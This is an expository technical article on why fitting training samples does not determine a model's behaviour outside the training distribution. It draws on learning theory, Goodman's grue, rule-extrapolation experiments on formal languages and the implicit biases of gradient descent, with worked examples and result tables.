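# Why learning a target from samples can differ from learning the target: generalisation beyond the training distribution in language models

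## What a set of examples leaves undecided

Machine learning fits a program to examples of a task, so that nobody has to write out the rules by hand. To get a program that adds, a trainer can collect sums with their answers and adjust the program's internal numbers until its output matches every answer. The program will then usually be right about other sums of the same kind, but it may be wrong about sums of a different kind. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that a model can fit five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers, and that this often happens in practice. Many functions agree with addition on every five-digit sum and disagree with it elsewhere, and training returns one of them. *Underdetermination* means that several functions fit the same data equally well.

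### Basic terms

The *target* is the function or probability distribution that generated the training examples and that the trainer wants the model to reproduce. A *sample* is one of these examples, consisting of an input and the target's output on it. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the samples are drawn. *Loss* is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on one sample. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over a distribution is the probability of an error on a sample drawn from it.

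The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs or responses that it gives non-zero probability. For example, six-digit sums are outside the support of a distribution over five-digit sums. The term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) is slightly looser and covers anything the training distribution produces rarely or never.

A language model fits this scheme as a function that takes a prompt x and gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x), with the probabilities summing to 1. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If "Paris" has probability 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and a full stop has probability 0.8 after that, then the response "Paris." has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the training text, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. *Beyond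 Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats both the next token and the whole token sequence as labels to predict, so the general theory of learning from samples covers both.

### Three points on a line

Take the target y = x and three samples of it, at x = 1, 2 and 3. Now consider the family

$$y = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3).$$

The product is zero at each of the three samples, so every value of c fits them with zero loss. Away from the samples the curves part company:

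| x | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a sample) | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 514 |

The 514 is 10 + 9 × 8 × 7. For any other number v, setting c = (v − 10)/504 gives a curve that passes through all three samples and takes the value v at x = 10.

Whether more data would help depends on where the data come from. If the training distribution is uniform over the interval from 0 to 4, a fourth sample will almost certainly differ from 1, 2 and 3, and within this family that one sample determines c. If the training distribution produces only the inputs 1, 2 and 3, a million more samples will repeat those points and leave c undetermined. Fitting the samples can therefore differ from learning the target in two ways. The *sample-size gap* comes from having few samples and shrinks as more arrive, while the *support gap* comes from samples never reaching part of the domain and remains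 even with infinite data.

Even the error that comes from having too few samples shrinks with more data only when the set of candidate functions is limited. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a learner who predicts from softness and colour whether a papaya is tasty. One candidate function returns the recorded answer for every papaya in the data and "not tasty" for every other papaya. It has zero loss on the data, but half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so it is wrong about half of new ones, however large the sample.

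### The guarantee and its limits

The standard theory therefore starts with a set H of candidate functions, which the learner fixes before seeing any data. Suppose that H is finite and contains the target f, and that the learner draws a set S of m samples independently from a training distribution D. In the simplest version, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove,

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr_{S\sim D^m}\!\Big[\,\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } h\in H \text{ that fits } S\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

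ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with the target on one random sample with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees on all m samples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing over all the candidates gives at most |H|e^(−εm), and the condition on m makes that no larger than δ. With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, 1,843 samples are enough.

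The same D both produces the samples and weights the errors. Mistakes outside its support have weight zero, so a function can make any number of them and still satisfy the bound. For example, when D covers only the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the curve with c = 1 has zero error under D but is off by 504 at x = 10.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give an example with images in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The function "cat or dog" fits these data, but so does "cat or dog, with the answer flipped if the top-left pixel is yellow", which a network can represent almost as easily. The flipped function is wrong on every test image whose top-left pixel is yellow.

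Aaronson and colleagues agree that nobody seriously expects a real network to flip its answers over one pixel, but they point out that the theorem does not rule it out. The lack of a guarantee is a poor predictor of failure in other cases too, since modern networks have so much capacity that the standard bounds cannot explain even their success on new samples from the training distribution.

### Rare inputs and absent inputs

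Aaronson and colleagues extend the guarantee to a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Their bound depends on ρ, the smallest ratio (strictly, the infimum) of training probability to test probability among events with test probability at least ε. The number of samples in the bound grows roughly as 1/ρ. If some kind of input makes up 10% of the test and 0.01% of the training data, ρ is at most 0.001, and the bound requires at least a thousand times as many samples. If inputs that never occur in training have a combined test probability of at least ε, ρ is 0 and the bound gives no finite number of samples.

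Yang and colleagues prove two results for a countably infinite set of inputs. First, if the set H of candidate functions is finite and every input has positive probability in training, then a finite number of samples is enough to learn every target in H, whatever the test distribution. Second, for any H with at least three functions and any test distribution that can produce every input, they construct a training distribution under which learning fails. For every learner and every number of samples, there is a target on which the error exceeds a fixed level with probability at least one half. This training distribution can produce infinitely many inputs, but none on which the candidates differ.

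Even when the training distribution has full support, identifying the target can take an impractical number of samples. György and colleagues consider pairs of binary numbers of equal length and two candidate rules, "the left number is greater than the right" and "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ uniformly random draws if each number has 50 digits. Every pair is in the support and both rules are simple. Yet with fewer than 2⁴⁹ samples (some 560 trillion), any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the rule when one of the two is the target. The wrong rule will hardly ever make a mistake on random pairs, so this failure matters only if it is important to handle ties correctly.

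Language models compute their probabilities with a formula that in principle never returns exactly zero, so text sampled from one has full support over all responses of a given length. But full support is of little use if a particular response would appear only once in the lifetime of the universe, which is why the definition of out-of-distribution includes "rarely".

### Grue

Nelson Goodman gave the classic statement of this problem in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman defines a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after t will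 be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. No stone has to change colour, because the hypotheses differ only about stones that nobody has examined yet. The time t therefore corresponds to the edge of the support.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* lays out, uses a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman favoured "green" because of its *entrenchment*, meaning that people have used it in successful predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever.

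How much of this was new is open to dispute. Norton's *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004) observes that philosophers had long known that past patterns can continue in many ways. The new part was the symmetry between the two vocabularies, which was supposed to show that no account of induction could choose between them. Norton argues that this symmetry undoes the argument. The older, weaker claim is enough for machine learning. A learning program always has a particular vocabulary, because its construction makes some functions easy to express and others hard. Aaronson and colleagues note that one could build a learner for which the flipped cat-or-dog function is the natural one, and that this learner would pick it.

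### Directions that never varied

In both Goodman's emeralds and the red pixel, something stayed constant throughout the data and then changed. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this case *hyperpolation* and distinguishes it from two others. *Interpolation* estimates a function at a point that is a weighted average of the data points, such as x = 2.5 in the polynomial example. *Extrapolation* goes beyond the data but stays on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data points span, as with x = 10. Hyperpolation goes outside that space. Suppose the three samples had a second input, z, that was 0 each time. Then y = x + kz fits them for every k, and estimating y at z = 1 requires hyperpolation.

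Ord shows that hyperpolation can sometimes work, even though the data contain no variation in z from which to estimate anything. The curve cos(√(x² + 400)) looks like a slightly distorted wave with an arbitrary constant in its formula. It is also a straight slice, 20 units off centre, through a circular ripple whose height at distance r from the middle is cos(r). The ripple's formula has no arbitrary constant, and someone who spots the ripple can fill in the whole surface from one slice. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same slice, and the reason to choose the ripple is a preference for simple functions rather than a rule of mathematics. Ord thinks hyperpolation is promising only where the full shape is simpler than the slice.

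### What fills the gap in a language model

*Inductive bias* is whatever favours one function that fits the examples over another. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for the choice of H. In a neural network it also includes the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers) and the initial weights. Some inductive bias is unavoidable, because training has to end with one function.

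The starting weights are especially important for language models because training happens in stages, each beginning from the weights the previous one produced. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and soon drifts to plant-breeding treaties and the Gregorian calendar. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, often of instructions with good responses. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, to make the preferred kind more likely. Lambert describes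 it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Each stage has its own training distribution, and the later datasets are usually far narrower than the pretraining text.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A language model's training data consist of prompts with responses, so a test can fall outside the training distribution because of the prompt or the response. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on English questions about orders, all with polite and accurate replies. A question in Finnish about tax law is unlike the training prompts. A question about a late parcel is similar to them, but a reply to it that invents a refund code is unlike the training responses.

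The polynomial example concerns unfamiliar inputs, and *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for outputs. Its training samples come uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Two models each put 90% of their probability there, but one spreads the other 10% between 2 and 6, and the other puts it between 7 and 8. Both give every training sample the same probability density, so their losses are identical on any amount of data, even though they generate quite different values one time in ten. A language model's loss likewise doesn't measure how the model distributes probability among responses that are missing from the data.

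Unfamiliar prompts come from users, but the model itself produces unfamiliar responses. Preference training can make these responses more common, because it shifts probability between responses based on comparisons that cover only a few of them.

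## Why a perfect language-model score does not fix behaviour on unseen prompts

Trainers usually judge a language model by its *test loss*, the average loss on fresh text from the training distribution. A low test loss shows that the sample-size gap is small, but the support gap can remain even when the test loss is as low as any model could reach. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, derive this result for prompts and support it with an experiment on small networks. They present the mathematics as well known and argue that its practical consequences for language models deserve more attention.

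### What the test loss averages over

Let p be the target's distribution over strings and q the model's. The *KL divergence* measures how far q is from p, averaged over strings that p produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The expected test loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on p, so a model with zero KL divergence has the best possible score.

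A language model writes one token at a time, which lets the sum split up by prefix:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here s runs over all possible beginnings of a string, p(s) is the probability that a string from the target begins with s, and the last factor compares the two distributions over the next token. A disagreement after s therefore worsens the score in proportion to p(s). If p(s) = 0, then p(·|s) is undefined, because computing it would require dividing by zero, and nothing the model does after s affects the score. The model still produces a continuation when a user types s, and any continuation is compatible with a perfect score.

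A model with a perfect score never generates a string that begins with the unseen prompt s, so the problem arises only when a user supplies s. Reizinger and colleagues call this problem *non-identifiability*, meaning that even infinite data do not single out one model. Preference losses similarly do not determine how a model treats responses that no comparison covers.

### Strings of a's and b's

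Their example is a target that produces only strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as "ab" and "aaabbb". Two rules together define this language. The number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, and no continuation can repair it. A continuation can still satisfy the first rule, since adding "bb" gives three of each letter. Adding a single "b" leaves the counts unequal. The target never produces a string that begins with "abaa", so a model can give either continuation and keep a perfect score. Reizinger and colleagues use the term *rule extrapolation* for following the first rule after a prompt has broken the second.

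To see what networks do in practice, they trained small Transformers (the architecture behind most large language models) on all of the about 128 valid strings up to length 256, so a shortage of samples did not affect the result. The test prompts were all 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's. Five of them, from "aaaaaaaa" to "aaaabbbb", begin a valid string, and the other 251 do not.

Besides the ordinary models, they trained two more kinds with an extra loss on strings whose first eight letters break the second rule. These strings ended with one letter too many of one kind for the "adversarial" models and with equal counts for the "oracle" models. This loss applied only to the letters after the eighth, so neither kind of model learned to predict such prompts.

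| Training | Validation loss | Equal counts kept after rule-breaking prompts | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| With adversarial data | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With helpful data | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses of the ordinary and adversarial models differ by less than the usual variation between runs. Someone who saw only the losses could not tell that one model keeps the rule nearly half the time and the other never does.

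The 43.7% is an average over 20 random seeds, and how impressive it is depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues set chance at zero because their untrained networks never followed the rule. A model that always stops immediately is a harder baseline. It would score 27.5% without counting anything, because 69 of the 251 rule-breaking prompts already contain four a's and four b's. All the ordinary runs beat that score, but by much less than they beat zero.

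### Rare prompts and in-context learning

Few real prompts have exactly zero probability under a language model's training distribution. If the target distribution gives every prompt a nonzero probability, zero KL divergence determines the model's behaviour after every prompt. But training never reaches zero divergence, and a model can get extremely close while behaving quite differently from the target on rare prompts.

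Suppose a certain kind of prompt begins one string in a billion, and the target continues it with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. A model that swaps these probabilities but matches the target everywhere else has a KL divergence of 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 on those prompts. Its overall KL divergence is only about 0.0000000018, which is too small for any practical test loss to detect.

Reizinger and colleagues apply this to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Einstein was", the model must infer that the task is to name a nationality. They start from a theorem that Xie and colleagues published in 2022. The theorem assumes simplified training text, in which each document has a hidden topic and a hidden state that changes at random from token to token. Under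 some further assumptions, a model that matches the distribution of this text exactly will rank the correct answer first once the prompt contains enough examples.

We can prove by construction that *nearly* matching a distribution is not enough. Suppose the distribution p has in-context learning, and fix the number of examples n. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers after a prompt with n examples. We build a new model q that gives the first answer probability (a₁ + a₂ − δ)/2 and the second (a₁ + a₂ + δ)/2, for some tiny δ, and otherwise matches p. If a₁ = 0.7, a₂ = 0.2 and δ = 0.002, the new probabilities are 0.449 and 0.451, so the wrong answer is now the most likely.

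The change is cheap for two reasons. No probability falls by much more than half, so the logarithm in the KL formula is never much above ln 2, or 0.69. And the change affects only documents that look like an n-example prompt, with a separator at regular intervals. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance of a separator in each of those places is below some constant c < 1, so the chance of n in a row is at most cⁿ. Together,

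$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\; C\,c^{\,n},\qquad C \text{ slightly above } \ln 2 .$$

With c = 1/2 and 30 examples, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For any distance ε > 0, with enough examples the altered model is within ε of p and still gets the answer wrong.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The proof constructs a separate model for each n, altered only on prompts with n examples, and gives no reason to think that training would produce such a model. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even fairly small Transformers with imperfect loss learn in context, and they conclude that something besides the loss must explain why.

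A near-perfect score does not determine a model's internal representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have a small KL divergence between them and still have highly dissimilar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constructs a pair with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. The two models represent the input identically, but the vectors they use to score the possible next tokens are dissimilar. Internal differences can affect how models perform after further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which networks with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

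### Other architectures and other rules

The a-and-b experiment used one architecture and one language. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended it to five architectures and six languages, each defined by two rules. The architectures were the Transformer; the LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory; the xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM; Mamba, which also keeps a running state; and a simple linear model. Each test prompt broke one rule, and the table shows how often the models still followed the other. "Random" is a model that picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely.

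| Language | Rule still open | Random | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b first, even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| n a's, then n b's | equal counts | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| nested and [ ] | [ ] nested and paired | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
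| n a's, n b's, n c's | equal counts | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| paired and [ ], nesting optional | [ ] paired | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

No architecture does best on every language. The Transformer is best or nearly best on the last four and worst on the first two. On ordinary prompts from those two languages, it kept the even-number rule only 39% and 16% of the time, so its failures there come mainly from not having learned the rule properly, rather than from failing to extrapolate it. Its test loss was still almost the same as the LSTM's, which is another reason not to infer behaviour from the loss.

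These figures average only five runs, and on the language of n a's and n b's the xLSTM's standard deviation is 25 percentage points. Mészáros and colleagues report the largest accuracy from each run, so the Transformer's 65.7% does not contradict the earlier 43.7%. Mamba's 29.6% on that language is hardly better than the 27.5% scored by the linear model, which learned little except to stop immediately.

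The target doesn't define how to continue "abaa", so keeping the equal-count rule isn't obviously right. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this criterion because it seemed reasonable. They then propose comparing models with an ideal learner, which would consider every computable explanation of the training data, give shorter programs more weight, and continue the prompt accordingly. Enough data would eventually outweigh the initial preference for short programs on familiar text, but the preference still affects the answer to a prompt of probability zero, even after infinite data.

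### Producing a language without identifying it

An older branch of theory, which doesn't use probabilities, shows that a model can write flawless text without having worked out what generated its training data. Here a *language* is any set of strings. An adversary picks a language K from a countable list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, … and shows the learner strings from K one at a time. Every string in K eventually appears. The learner never sees a string labelled as outside K, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

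In 1967 Mark Gold asked when a learner can *identify* K in the limit, meaning that from some step onwards it always names the correct language. No algorithm can do this for every countable list. It is impossible even for the regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. It is also impossible for any list that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines a "superfinite" class this way.

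Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that, leaving aside computability, identification is possible if and only if every language L on the list has a finite subset T such that no language on the list both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside L, whose examples would never contradict the guess.

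Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed the task so that the learner only has to *generate*. From some step onwards, it must always output a string that belongs to K and has not yet appeared. They proved that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages and every order in which the adversary shows the strings. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate Lᵢ, but not whether it belongs to K.

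They illustrate the contrast with whole numbers instead of strings. The candidates are all the infinite arithmetic progressions, running either upwards from a starting point or in both directions. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps counting upwards and the learner fails on that target. Otherwise, the adversary lists all the integers while the learner keeps changing its guess forever. Generating is easy by comparison. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can safely generate 11, 14 and 17, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

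For harder lists, Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep a candidate if it contains everything shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains everything shown. The kept candidates are nested. After finitely many steps, K is permanently among them, and those further down the list are subsets of K. At each step, the learner considers one more candidate and generates from the last one kept, without needing to identify K.

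However, the learner may end up using only a small part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied generators that learn from random samples rather than samples chosen by an adversary. They proved that, for most lists of candidates, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both avoid invalid strings and cover all the unseen valid ones. If the generator also receives examples of strings outside K, it can do both for every countable list.

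None of this helps with "abaa". Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem only to prompts they call *robust*, which have arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, make essentially the same assumption when they ask how many examples a learner needs. Neither theory covers a prompt that no valid string begins with.

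Even for prompts that qualify, the guarantee can have little practical use. The strings of n a's and n b's form a *context-free* language. Context-free languages can express nesting, and not all of them are regular. For any finite list of infinite context-free languages, some number of examples is enough for generation, but Butoi and Cotterell show that no algorithm can compute such a number from the grammars in general, with or without prompts.

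### How far the argument goes

The non-identifiability argument concerns the loss. It does not predict that models will behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar prompts, and the a-and-b experiment is evidence that they don't. The adversarial models show that 0% is attainable at practically the same loss, yet the 20 ordinary runs averaged 43.7%, with a standard deviation of under five percentage points. Something other than the loss made the ordinary runs behave similarly, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias.

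Sometimes models fail consistently on unseen prompts. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems without zeros, so the digit 0 appeared only as the last digit of some answers. The models included a small Transformer and three networks the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of those three had been pretrained on web text. Accuracy on new problems without zeros levelled off as training went on, but accuracy on problems with zeros showed no sign of improving in any model.

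In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. The training strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets were also properly nested, and the rest met neither condition, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as "())(", which a network would accept if it counted and reject if it checked the nesting.

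On unfamiliar inputs, most networks fell into a counting group or a nesting group, depending partly on their depth, training settings and random seed. If the networks were behaving arbitrarily, we would expect their answers to be scattered. Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". For "the dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "can the dog that swim will bark" and the second gives "will the dog that can swim bark".

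The bracket experiment also produced a small third group of networks, which accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They did not follow this rule on the training data, where it gets half of the invalid strings wrong. A network can therefore follow one rule on familiar inputs and another on unseen inputs, and the second rule need not fit the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

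## How training settles on one of the functions that fit

Training changes a network's weights in small steps until the loss is low. When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the starting point and the steps determine which one training reaches. In linear regression, both are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the target is y = 2x₁. In every training example x₂ equals x₁, so the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The target's weights are (2, 0), but (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−5, 7) fit the training data equally well.

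*Gradient descent*, the basic procedure for training networks, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, one example changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1=-\eta\,e\,x_1,\qquad \Delta w_2=-\eta\,e\,x_2,$$

where e is the prediction minus the right answer and η sets the size of the step. Since x₁ = x₂, both weights always change by the same amount. Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay equal, and the only equal weights that add up to 2 are (1, 1). With the single example x₁ = x₂ = 1 and η = 0.25, both weights go from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1.

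| Input (x₁, x₂) | Target | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), like the training data | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data perfectly, and of all the weights that fit, it has the smallest sum of squares. In the example, (1, 1) has a sum of squares of 2, while the target's weights, (2, 0), have a sum of squares of 4. This *minimum-norm* property is the starting point for theoretical results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) and *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024).

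The result depends on the starting point. Training doesn't change the difference between the two weights, so a model that starts at (3, 1) ends at (2, 0), which is the target, and one that starts at (1, 3) ends at (0, 2), which ignores x₁. Pretraining biases fine-tuning in the same way, by setting its starting point.

The function that training reaches also depends on the units of the inputs. If the second input is the same quantity in units ten times smaller, then x₂ = 10x₁, and every step changes w₂ ten times as much as w₁. Training from zero now ends at (2/101, 20/101), and 99% of each prediction comes from x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model outputs about 0.02 instead of 2. How the inputs are represented is therefore part of the inductive bias, much as the choice between "green" and "grue" was in Goodman's puzzle.

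D'Amour and colleagues show how the starting point of fitting affects the result in a standard epidemic model, which has an infection rate β and an average length of illness D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with a five-day illness and β = 0.15 per day with a twenty-day illness both give growth of 0.1 per day, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got, and forecasts that fitted the same early data could differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

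They also give a real example of x₁ ≈ x₂. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so a linear model that predicts a trait can use any one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on new people from the mostly British training population. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank in the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other test (0.135).

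### An input that never varies

Now suppose there is a third input, x₃, which is 0 in every training example, and the target is y = 2x₁ + 5x₃. The update for w₃ is a multiple of x₃, so it is always zero, and w₃ keeps its starting value. Trainers often also penalise large weights or use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, then 5,000 steps reduce w₃ to less than 1% of its starting value, because the examples never change it. The trained model almost ignores x₃, so its answer is about 5 too low when x₃ = 1. Training would have produced the same model if the true weight had been −5 or 500, because the training examples would have been the same.

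If x₃ is always 1 instead, its effect looks the same as that of the *intercept*, a constant the model adds to every prediction. The model fits the data whenever w₃ and the intercept add up to 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent sets each to 2.5, just as it split the weight between x₁ and x₂. A penalty on w₃ but not on the intercept then moves all 5 into the intercept, and x₃ again has no effect on the prediction. An instruction that appears in every fine-tuning prompt is a constant input like x₃.

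Networks with several layers can learn the same function without any penalty. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two kinds of linear network with very small starting weights. The intercept in the last layer gets full-sized updates from the start, while updates to the other weights are tiny because they are scaled by the tiny weights in other layers. The intercept therefore fits the constant part of the target before the weight on the constant input has grown.

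### The lowest-degree fit

Abbe and colleagues mainly study functions of bits, where each bit is either 1 or −1. Their simplest example is the product x₀x₁, and the training data leaves out the case where both bits are −1.

| x₀ | x₁ | Target x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (not in training) | 1 | −3 |

The two functions agree on the training data because (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is zero whenever at least one bit is 1. Adding any multiple of that expression to the target gives another function that fits:

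$$x_0x_1+c\,(1-x_0)(1-x_1).$$

On the missing input this equals 1 + 4c, so it can take any value. With c = −1 the product cancels, leaving x₀ + x₁ − 1.

Any function of ±1 bits is a sum of terms, each a number times a product of different bits. (Powers are unnecessary because the square of a bit is 1.) The *degree* of a term is the number of bits in it. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the function that fits all the training data with as little weight as possible on high-degree terms. It minimises the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then breaks ties at the next degree down, and so on. This rule determines exactly one function. For the product, that function is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has no degree-two term. When two bits always agree, the rule selects x₁ + x₂ over 2x₁ because 1² + 1² is less than 2². This is the same even split as in linear regression.

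Abbe and colleagues prove that a simple network, the *random features model*, learns this function. Its first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. Training is therefore a linear regression on those outputs, so gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. With d input bits, the squared coefficient of a degree-k term in a typical random feature is about 1/dᵏ, so the trained weights need a sum of squares of order dᵏ to produce a degree-k term of ordinary size. With 100 bits, a degree-two term needs a sum of squares about 100 times as large as a degree-one term does, so the smallest weights that fit give the lowest degree. The theorem assumes that d is very large, that the target depends on only a few of the bits, and that the network's activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron) meets certain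 conditions.

The evidence for Transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained them on three targets with 15 input bits, including the product above, using every input outside the missing region. On average over ten runs, the learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree interpolators for all three targets.

A preference for low degree could also explain why networks fail on longer problems than those they trained on. The *parity* of an input is the product of all its bits, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. If every training input has at most r bits equal to −1, some polynomial of degree r or less fits all the examples. For three bits and r = 1, that polynomial is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It gives −3 for inputs with two −1s, where the parity is 1, and −5 for the input with three, where the parity is −1. In an experiment with 15 bits, Abbe and colleagues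 found that the fewer −1s the training examples could contain, the less a network learned of the true 15-bit product.

### Building in a different preference

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the product experiment in *Making Transformers Logical*. In all five runs, their default Transformers got every seen input right and every unseen input wrong. The researchers then kept the training data the same but changed the networks' *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input draws on each of the others. They used a *mask*, a set of numbers added to the attention scores, to favour interaction between the first two bits and suppress the rest.

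| Version | Seen inputs correct | Unseen inputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 0% |
| Random mask | 100% | 0% |
| Same pattern in the ordinary attention weights at the start | 100% | 0% |
| Mask, strength 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Mask, strength 10 | 100% | 59% |
| Mask, strength 20, kept fixed | 100% | 80% |
| Mask, strength 20, trainable | 100% | 100% |

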